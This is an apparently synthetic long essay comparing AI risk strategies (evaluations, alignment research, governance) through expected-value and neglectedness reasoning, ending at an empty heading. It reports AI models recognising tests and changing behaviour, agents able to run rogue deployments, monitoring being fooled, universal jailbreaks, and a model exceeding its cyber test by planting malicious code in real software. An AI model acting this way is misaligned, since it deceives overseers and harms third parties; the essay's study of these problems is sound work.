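# Comparing AI risk strategies: evaluations, governance and ecosystem-building

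## What is being compared, and in what terms

People who want to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI have limited money and time, and they disagree about how to use them. Some favour technical work on AI models. Others favour changing the laws and company policies that govern how developers build those models, or training and organising more people to do both kinds of work. Comparing these strategies means estimating how much each one lowers the risk per additional dollar or year of work.

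### The risk at issue

"Catastrophe" covers several outcomes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as help with biological weapons), malfunctions (which include people losing control of AI systems) and systemic risks (such as upheaval in labour markets). Debates about strategy mostly concern the more severe risks in the first two categories. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, defines catastrophe more narrowly, as an irreversible loss of human control. According to the paper, the danger grows as models improve, because stronger models are more likely to develop aims nobody intended and are harder to contain once they do. Nobody knows how likely any of these outcomes is.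 According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the evidence on catastrophic risk comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessment, with little real-world exposure so far.

### Three families of work

Technical work deals with the AI systems themselves. It includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the research into assessing risks before deployment, building systems that verifiably meet a specification, monitoring systems and intervening when they go wrong, and making society more resilient to failures that still occur. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, independently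 evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary in 2026.

Governance work tries to shape the rules under which people build and use AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of the field's vocabulary, defines those rules broadly to include norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. Policy research looks for good rules, and policy advocacy tries to get governments or companies to adopt them. One example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Governance work includes drafting a bill that requires developers to publish and follow a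 framework.

Ecosystem-building, also called field-building or capacity-building, enlarges or improves the field that works on evaluations and governance. It includes fellowships that screen junior researchers, train them and place them in jobs, as well as new organisations and new funding channels.

These strategies overlap. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from the expertise researchers gain, the authority they acquire and the newcomers they bring in, rather than from the written answers it produces. If that is roughly right, a grant for a policy paper mostly funds ecosystem-building. The figure is one practitioner's guess, made when the field was much smaller.

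### Theories of change

A theory of change states the causal chain from an activity to the outcome its backers hope for, along with the assumption behind each link. Maas counts five terms for this connection between an immediate intervention and its eventual goal, including "path to impact". *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, from the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), shows how an organisation might use that term. FRI looked for the best ways to reduce suffering, and its path to impact was the direct intervention that its research would eventually have to lead to.

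The phrase "theory of impact" is Dafoe's, and his model has two stages. First, research produces assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights or advisers with credibility and connections. Later, those assets help a chief executive, diplomat or head of state make an important decision better.

Maas adds three more precise terms. A key actor is one whose decisions strongly shape how advanced AI turns out, such as the leadership of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models). A lever is a tool that a key actor can use, and a pathway is a way for everyone else to influence key actors. The chain below uses these terms to set out each step from a single evaluation to a lower risk of catastrophe.

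| Link | Assumption |
|---|---|
| An evaluator tests a model before release and finds that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. | The test brings out what the model can really do. |
| The evaluator writes up the finding (the asset). | Readers understand the report and trust the evaluator. |
| The report reaches the developer's leadership, whose safety framework calls for precautions in such a case (the pathway). | The framework covers this danger, and the leadership keeps to it under commercial pressure. |
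| The developer adds safeguards or delays the release (the lever). | The safeguards withstand people who try to get round them. |
| Fewer people can make such a weapon, and the chance of catastrophe falls. | No other developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards. |

The evidence linking testing to lower risk is stronger for some steps than for others. Testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. But they also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In those cases, testing at least affected the developers' decisions. No one has measured whether safeguards lower the chance of catastrophe.

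Since every link has to hold, the probabilities multiply. If each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. A sceptic who accepts the other four estimates but gives only a 10 percent chance that developers will heed bad news gets about 4 percent, and so values the work about one-eighth as much.

Real chains also branch, so the simple product is too pessimistic. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work on capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment that is meant to inform both company risk management and government risk tracking. If a company ignores a finding, a regulator may still act on it.

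People draw different chains because they disagree about the conditions in which a chain has to work. Maas's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a companion review of the literature, calls these conditions strategic parameters. Some are technical, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard alignment is. Others concern who will build advanced AI, or which kinds of rules can work. Disagreements about these parameters are often cruxes, meaning that resolving them would change which strategy a person favours.

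### Expected, counterfactual and marginal value

A chain of steps that succeeds a third of the time can still be worth funding if its expected value is high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours scores a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. It acknowledges that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally, but treats the rule as a good approximation.

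For catastrophic risk, the calculation uses a probability that changes over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. A research programme that cut the hazard by a tenth, to 0.009, would lower that probability to about 10.2 percent. The programme's expected value for the year is the difference, roughly one percentage point, multiplied by the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Later years add to this value because knowledge gained now continues to protect people from later and stronger models.

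Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a team publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, and a rival would have published the same method eight months later. The team's counterfactual contribution is making the method available eight months earlier. That may be worth very little, or a great deal if a dangerous model appears during those months. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that valuing research at its average worth assumes nobody will ever do the work we leave undone now, when in practice somebody probably will do it later.

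Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or hour. It is usually lower than the average value because people tend to take the best opportunities first. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) proposes a rule of thumb that benefits in fields made up of many dissimilar problems grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. That is, B = k × ln(R) + c, where B is the benefit, R is the resources, and k and c are constants. The next dollar then adds k/R. Each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress but requires twice as many additional resources as the previous doubling.

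His worked example comes from medicine. If spending on medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3 percent increase in spending adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. AI safety has no equivalent of life expectancy to use in this calculation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

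### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Where nobody can measure the good done by an extra dollar directly, it may help to split it into parts that are easier to guess. The most common way of doing so began with the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and 80,000 Hours developed a quantitative version. It has three factors, each of them a ratio:

- Importance (or scale) = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
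- Tractability (or solvability) = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, which is marginal value. "Percentage of the problem solved" cancels between importance and tractability, and "percentage increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness.

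Suppose two fields are equally important and equally tractable, but one receives $400m a year and the other $40m. An extra $400,000 increases the larger budget by 0.1 percent and the smaller by 1 percent. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar adds k/R, where R is the field's current funding and k is the same for both fields, so it does ten times as much in the smaller field. The two fields would benefit equally from an extra dollar only if the smaller one were ten times less tractable. For example, if doubling the larger field's budget would solve 10 percent of its problem, doubling the smaller field's budget would have to solve only 1 percent.

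The tenfold figure holds only for small sums. A grant of $40m would double the smaller field but enlarge the other by a tenth, so under logarithmic returns it would achieve about seven times as much in the smaller one. The figure also depends on returns being logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt notes that the logarithmic rule breaks down at the very start and the very end of a field, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. (Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors, an uncertain proxy for progress.) With square-root returns and the same constant in both fields, the next dollar does only about 3.2 times as much in the smaller one. This matters here because much of AI safety is young.

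The framework's inventors built it for choosing between problems such as global health and factory farming, but 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* also recommends it for comparing projects within one area. Technical work, governance and ecosystem-building address the same catastrophe, so their importance is much the same and the argument is mostly about tractability. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* likewise observes that disputes over strategy within a cause tend to depend on tractability, and that they can get vicious. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast.

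Neglectedness is easier to count, and critics think people rely on it too much. *Against neglectedness* makes this complaint about the 80,000 Hours version. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that if other funders are partly rational and partly share your values, they will already have put more money into the more important and tractable causes. A small budget is then partly a sign that informed people considered the cause and chose not to fund it. Marginal impact still rises with neglectedness, but more slowly than diminishing returns alone would imply. The objection is strongest where funders share a goal and read the same research, which is truer of AI safety funders than of philanthropy as a whole.

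A narrow, well-chosen target nearly always scores better than a broad one, so "tests for biological weapons capability" will outscore "governance" before anyone has looked at the merits. Indirect effort is also hard to count. A company that makes its models follow instructions more faithfully because customers pay for it may be doing some alignment research without counting it as such. For such cases, 80,000 Hours advises counting only deliberate effort under neglectedness and lowering the tractability score where others are already doing much of the work for their own reasons.

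### Why the usual tools of charity evaluation fit badly

An evaluator of malaria charities can compare deaths in villages that received bednets with deaths in villages that did not. Decades of spending on malaria, HIV and tuberculosis also give a fair idea of what further spending would achieve. An irreversible loss of control over AI would happen at most once, and there is no second world to serve as a comparison group. A year without catastrophe is weak evidence for any one programme, since the year might well have passed safely without it. Evaluators can count tests run, laws passed and researchers trained, but the assumptions that connect these early steps to the outcome remain untested. Waiting for better data can leave society exposed, while acting early can entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

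The value of each strategy also depends on the others. Dafoe observes that they are sometimes substitutes, as when progress in managing competition between developers reduces the burden on safety research, and sometimes complements, as when technical verification methods make an international agreement possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of researchers who use current AI systems to help with safety research. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. A rule that slows development would therefore let safety researchers achieve more at each level, and an evaluator who scored the rule and the research separately would have no obvious way to divide the credit.

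## The case for technical work: evaluations and alignment research

People who favour technical work disagree about which kind to fund. Some want to test AI models for dangerous abilities, so that developers and governments know when to take precautions. Others argue that testing alone doesn't remove any danger, and would rather fund alignment research.

### From a named threat to an enforced precaution

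Beth Barnes, who founded METR, set out the original case for evaluations in 2023, when the group was called ARC Evals. Barnes reasoned that an AI catastrophe requires somebody to decide to build or release the system that causes it. That person probably either believes the system is safe, or knows it is risky but expects a competitor to build something just as dangerous. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief that a dangerous system is safe. It would also ease the fear of competitors, because companies could agree beforehand on what each must do once a model passes a certain point.

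Putting this into practice takes five steps:

1. Evaluators name a threat. Barnes's team began with a model that copies itself to new servers, acquires money and avoids shutdown, because many other paths to catastrophe pass through that stage.
2. They test for the ability. The team connected a language model to a program that let it run commands on a server, and gave it parts of the larger job, such as writing a convincing phishing message or starting a copy of itself on a rented machine.
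3. They set a threshold, the result at which a developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do this kind of harm.
4. The developer ties the threshold to a precaution, such as better protection against theft of the model or a halt to training.
5. Somebody makes sure that the developer follows through. Barnes hoped that friendly companies would sign up first and that governments would later make the finished standards mandatory.

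The models of 2023 were far from the threshold. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, searched a file, got a blank result and then summarized matches that did not exist. Barnes wanted testers to fix mistakes like this by hand and see whether the model then finished the task or hit five new obstacles, which would show how close it was to succeeding. Such testing is slow and partly subjective, because a person has to play the victim of the scam and judge whether the model succeeded. Barnes thought a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a possibly dangerous model could reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking it.

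Linking steps three and four was meant to change what companies worked on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, describes the aim as a "forcing function": a company that may not train a stronger model until certain protections are in place has a reason to build them quickly. (Anthropic has since revised its commitments.)

The original tests did not measure alignment. When Barnes's team asked a model to take a dangerous step, it tried and failed rather than refusing, so its limited capability was the only reason to feel safe. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said that, as a general rule, evaluators should test whatever the argument for a system's safety most depends on. For the models of 2024, that was still their limited capability. Later it might be their alignment, or the measures that keep a misaligned model under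 control.

By 2026, the weakness of AI systems was no longer enough on its own to argue that they were safe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

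Much therefore depends on whether companies would notice a misbehaving model. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as one, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, and current models do their difficult reasoning in text that monitors can read. METR took this as a sign that the monitoring would be very hard for current models to beat.

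The study also shifted assessment from a single model on its release date to a whole company at regular intervals. A model can do damage while only its developer's staff are using it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes warned against letting the gap grow between what companies have internally and what outsiders have meaningfully examined.

### Other ways for a test to matter

One way a test can lower risk is by triggering precautions that a company has promised in advance. By 2026 Barnes described METR's purpose more broadly, as keeping the world from being taken by surprise. In this view, METR should keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, stay neutral, and explain rather than try to persuade. Barnes thought the broad theory of change had stayed fairly constant, but acknowledged that conditional commitments might have had more emphasis earlier.

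Some precautions need no threshold. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, works with companies to strengthen safeguards based on its findings. Safeguards seem to be improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. This is a roughly 40-fold improvement, although the testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the institute's testing and how much the companies would have made anyway.

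Tests can also inform governments. The institute's trends report gives officials data on what the systems can do, without recommending policies. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Officials still need to understand the results and have the power to act on them.

A third use of evaluations is to help people who disagree about alignment agree on what to do. Some expect alignment to be easy and others expect it to be nearly impossible, and argument has not resolved this disagreement. They may still be able to agree on what a developer should do if a model shows a particular ability, especially if the optimists doubt that it ever will. For this to work, both sides have to accept the test before they see the result.

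Finally, testing prepares for a time when politicians are more willing to act, perhaps after a serious incident. An organisation that already has working methods and a reputation for neutrality could then help them respond sensibly. Barnes also hopes that METR's involvement will make companies more likely to disclose incidents and analyse them properly. The value of this preparation is hard to check, because even useful preparation could go years without visible influence if that moment has not yet come.

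Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, describes how evaluations shape the research field itself. Tests first show that a threat exists, then measure how often the behaviour appears in realistic conditions. Funders and researchers can use the results to decide which problems deserve the most effort. On this view, an evaluation can be useful even if no company or government reads it. But a poor evaluation, such as one that counts obedience to odd instructions as scheming, will draw people away from more serious problems.

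### Why measure a danger you cannot remove?

None of these routes makes a dangerous model safe. If a test shows that a model deceives its users, the developer can delay its release, add safeguards or release it anyway. Barnes hoped that evaluations might give researchers about a year with very capable models, which they could use or study to improve alignment. The extra year would help only as much as that research did. If nobody has a promising method, the developer faces the same choice a year later, with competitors closer behind.

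In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160m to Resolution, a nonprofit working on such methods that researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus had founded the month before. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Of the total, $108m is guaranteed and $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

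Resolution's founders think that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. In its launch statement, Resolution argues that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear. Their methods work, but give little insight into when they will stop working. A developer can watch a model behave well in training and tests, but the developer also needs some reason to expect the same behaviour in long real-world tasks, where nobody can check every step. The developer needs that reason before training a superintelligence, because afterwards may be too late.

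Resolution is looking for two kinds of reason. One is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, the method behind today's models, which would let researchers rule out certain outcomes based on the training data and procedure. The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to find one for them. It wants proofs that hold under simplifying assumptions, and then experiments that bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

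The founders admit that they know of no single approach likely to succeed, so they pursue many at once in one organisation, where a partial success in one area might fill a gap in another. One example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the flaws in their arguments. Game theory might show that the stable outcomes of the debate are safe, but that result is useless if training never reaches them, and learning theory could help to tell whether it does.

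Resolution also plans to have AI systems do much of the work. Coding agents can now run experiments, and in 2026 an AI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Theory should make this automation safer to rely on, because researchers can check a result against both a proof and an experiment. Resolution writes that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But choosing the right definitions and questions takes judgement, and mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research are not working against it.

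This theory of change also has weak points. The ideas have to work on real networks and be ready before superintelligence arrives, and developers have to be persuaded to use them. Resolution itself says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train frontier models. The supply of experienced researchers also limits hiring, whatever the budget, and the founders concede that they may draw some away from other groups.

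Alignment research and evaluations also partly overlap. Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because it might find only obstacles, and it would then want to say so loudly. Those findings would serve the same purpose as an alarming test result. Alignment researchers also need good tests to tell whether a method has worked.

Existing funding matters to a donor choosing between evaluations and alignment research. METR raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, less than half of Resolution's grant. Alignment also has plenty of other funding. Total support for UK AISI's Alignment Project had reached £27m when its first 60 awards were announced, and the AI companies do much alignment research themselves. Anyone who favours alignment because it is neglected now has to specify which part is neglected. Resolution points to theory, because it believes that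 safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

### What a test can establish

Even if everyone acts in good faith on evaluation results, those results may miss some of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test sets a lower bound on a model's abilities. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with better instructions, extra training or better tools.

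Their main example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the flaws when researchers first ran the test. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who took the first result as the limit of the model's ability would have been badly wrong.

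A model's failure on a test for a dangerous ability can be evidence that it lacks the ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would detect the ability, which the score itself does not show. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has the ability, and their test would detect it nine times in ten if it were there. If the model fails the test, the chance falls to about 4 percent (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If the test would detect the ability only half the time, the chance falls to about 18 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If a model with the ability would always hide it, the chance stays at 30 percent.

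People with different theories of how AI works will therefore interpret the same score differently. Two deliberately unrealistic models illustrate this. The first is a table of stored answers to the exact test questions, so it appears to have a dangerous skill but cannot answer any other question. The second appears safe because it recognises test questions and passes them to a harmless component, while using its full abilities everywhere else. Most people would reasonably dismiss both, but they would do so because of their beliefs about how models learn and generalise. Someone who believes that advanced models may learn to deceive will take the second more seriously, and more tests of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

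For misuse, the problem is manageable in principle, because evaluators only need to find more of a model's abilities than the people who would abuse it could. They can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, provided nobody steals or publishes the model. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo. Extra training can force a model to show abilities it has been hiding, but trainers need examples of the task, and they have none for attacks no human has thought of.

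Tests of future models depend on still more assumptions. Developers look for precursor abilities, easier skills that ought to appear before the dangerous one, and leave a "safety buffer" between the two so that they have time to react. Barnes suggested testing at short intervals during training, which helps if the dangerous ability appears soon after the precursor, but not if both appear together.

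A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), lists the assumptions a regulator would have to check. The first three rows below concern existing models and the rest concern future ones.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm. | Perhaps for misuse. Much harder for AI acting on its own, which may notice routes that people miss. |
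| A model that fails the test task cannot do the real one. | Perhaps for misuse, with enough expertise. Unclear for AI acting on its own. |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. | Perhaps for misuse, if they have better access than the public. Unclear for AI acting on its own. |
| They have foreseen the threats from the next model. | Not yet for misuse. Not feasible for AI acting on its own. |
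| The tasks measure the precursor abilities properly, and evaluators bring those abilities out in full (two assumptions). | The same difficulties as with existing models. |
| The precursors have to come before the dangerous ability. | Not rigorously. |
| The gap between them is wide enough to catch. | No. Nobody can predict its size. |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable. | Possibly, if developers report honestly. |
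| Their forecasts are accurate. | Not yet. There is no track record. |

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish such a list, with a justification for each item, and outside experts to review it. They say development of high-risk systems should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications fall short. Since they also think that many of the assumptions cannot be justified well at present, a regulator who applied this rule strictly might have to halt frontier development now. A regulator unwilling to do that has to treat test results as partial evidence and say how much weight to give them.

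METR's 2026 study is a partial answer to this. Its conclusion that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment is a kind of upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot provide. But their argument applies to methods that rely on a model's observed behaviour, and METR also had information that outsiders can get only if a company gives them access. For example, it knew from the companies that the design of each one's best model prevented long chains of reasoning unless the model wrote them out.

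### Models that recognise the test

The hidden-component model is less far-fetched now that real models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same way whether or not it is a test. A model could be fully aware of being tested and still give trustworthy results, as long as its behaviour did not change.

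Evaluation awareness is very common in the newest models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own investigators looked more narrowly for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of the transcripts from their automated audit, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

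*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open-weight models (models that anyone can download) also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible test. The comparison was observational, so the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways, and the effect was not consistent. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified a simulated evaluation and considered that the right answer might be to refuse, but concluded that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done", and the model poured.

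If the gap is real, its importance depends on how often models notice they are being tested. Suppose a model acts unsafely 24 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 39 percent when it does not. If it suspects 6 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 38 percent, close to the truth. If it suspects 96 percent of them, they will measure about 25 percent and underestimate the danger by more than a third. But a simple correction is unlikely to work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated.

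In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it access to the real internet, as was usual in its cyber tests. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it tried to plant malicious code in software that outsiders maintained. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

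Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model thought nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, since this model was wrong about what was real. Good behaviour should count for less when a model suspects a test. Newer models did behave better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated.

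Any estimate of what testing achieves should also include the incident as a drawback. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations afterwards. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring the institute added before resuming most of its work.

### False assurance and faster progress

A more basic worry is that some safety tests do not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely safety scores followed general ability. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score, which is the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

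MT-Bench, which rates how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1 percent correlation. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these two supposed measures of alignment looked much like capability measures too. A company could train a larger model, score higher and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

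Raising a score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a model that understands instructions better may well cause fewer accidents. But commercial developers would have built the more capable model anyway, so a safety grant that only raises such a score has little counterfactual impact.

Their study covers older chat models, and more recent work on AI agents points to a different conclusion. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores in its first 21 models, but only −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Models of similar ability from different companies differed in how safe they were. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 may even rightly score worse on safety than GPT-2, because GPT-2 lacked the capability to help design a weapon. So the criticism that safety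 scores merely measure capability does not hold for agent tests in general. These tests have other faults, however. Of the 40 that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified, 34 ran in closed test environments. Several did find agents that recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, which a test of safety knowledge alone would miss.

Even a sound test can reassure people too much. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they disclosed all of this at the top of the review. Readers who hear only that METR reviewed the report may still be more reassured than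 such a light review justifies.

How much harm a weak test does depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the test does little harm and may reveal a problem that can be fixed. A weak test is dangerous when a clean result persuades a hesitant company or regulator to allow something they would otherwise have stopped. This should happen more often as models get stronger, so a level of rigour that was acceptable in 2023 may not be acceptable now.

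Tests can also exaggerate a threat. One defence of frightening demonstrations is that they bring in money and talent even when they overstate the danger. Mayne thinks this is probably true at first but objects to the later harms, which include lost credibility with funders and the public and a field that can no longer tell whether it is making progress.

The most serious objection to safety work is that it speeds up AI. Barnes acknowledged in 2023 that showing what models can do might inspire somebody to build a product or a scam, and that companies might start competing on a measure of danger. The proposed safeguards were to keep most findings private and have an outside board review the work. Barnes also argued that a small group adds little to what companies and the public are already doing to get more out of models.

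METR is less marginal than it was. Its best-known result is a graph of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, by an evaluator who once built a task for METR, points out that partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the graph in January 2026 as the exponential curve to bet on. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the forecast about chips that became a target because every chipmaker feared falling behind it. The best counter-argument in the essay is that governments also learn from the graph, and may serve the public better than investors do.

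A commenter replied that the graph appeared only in March 2025, after several of the models on it, and that progress follows from computing power and data whatever anyone believes. The first point is true, but the graph could still have affected investment since then. As for the second, computing power costs money, and investors' beliefs help determine how much of it companies can buy. But investors had plenty of other reasons to back AI by 2026, and nobody has estimated how much investment the graph added.

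Alignment research can be criticized on the same grounds. A method that makes models do what people want also makes them easier to sell, and Resolution's tools for automating alignment research might help others automate AI research in general. Resolution plans no large training runs and will review its findings for possible misuse before publishing them. Whether these precautions are enough depends on how much of the work helps safety more than capability. *Measuring is not enough anymore* applies a similar standard to evaluations and does not criticize most of METR's other work, such as its tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning. A company that competes for a high score on these tests makes its models easier to oversee.

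## The case for governance: policy research and advocacy

A test result or an alignment method protects people only if developers act on it. Even if most do, a single developer that doesn't could cause a catastrophe. People who favour governance work therefore want rules that every developer has to follow. They disagree about whether those rules need more study or more advocacy, and about how much the rules should forbid.

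### The cost of holding back alone

Suppose two companies are equally close to a powerful new model, and a precaution would delay either one by six months. Neither loses ground if both take it, but if only one does, its rival sells the better model for half a year and spends the income on building the next. So both may skip the precaution, even if each would prefer that both took it. A law that binds both companies removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Dafoe expects the temptation to cut corners to be strongest when developers or countries believe they are in a race that only one can win.

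Some people in the industry describe the same competitive pressure. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies were focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and for governments to help companies coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported pacing development, while other tech leaders objected to the idea that companies could not ensure safety alone. Executives can have other reasons to want rules, such as burdening smaller rivals, but their requests are consistent with the claim that the first company to hold back puts itself at a disadvantage.

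A company could pause alone in a limited way. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which a developer stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment work and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. That sets the developer back much less than an open-ended halt. Irving thinks it is not necessarily easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. Inspectors with legal powers could supply better evidence.

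### Research as preparation for a decision

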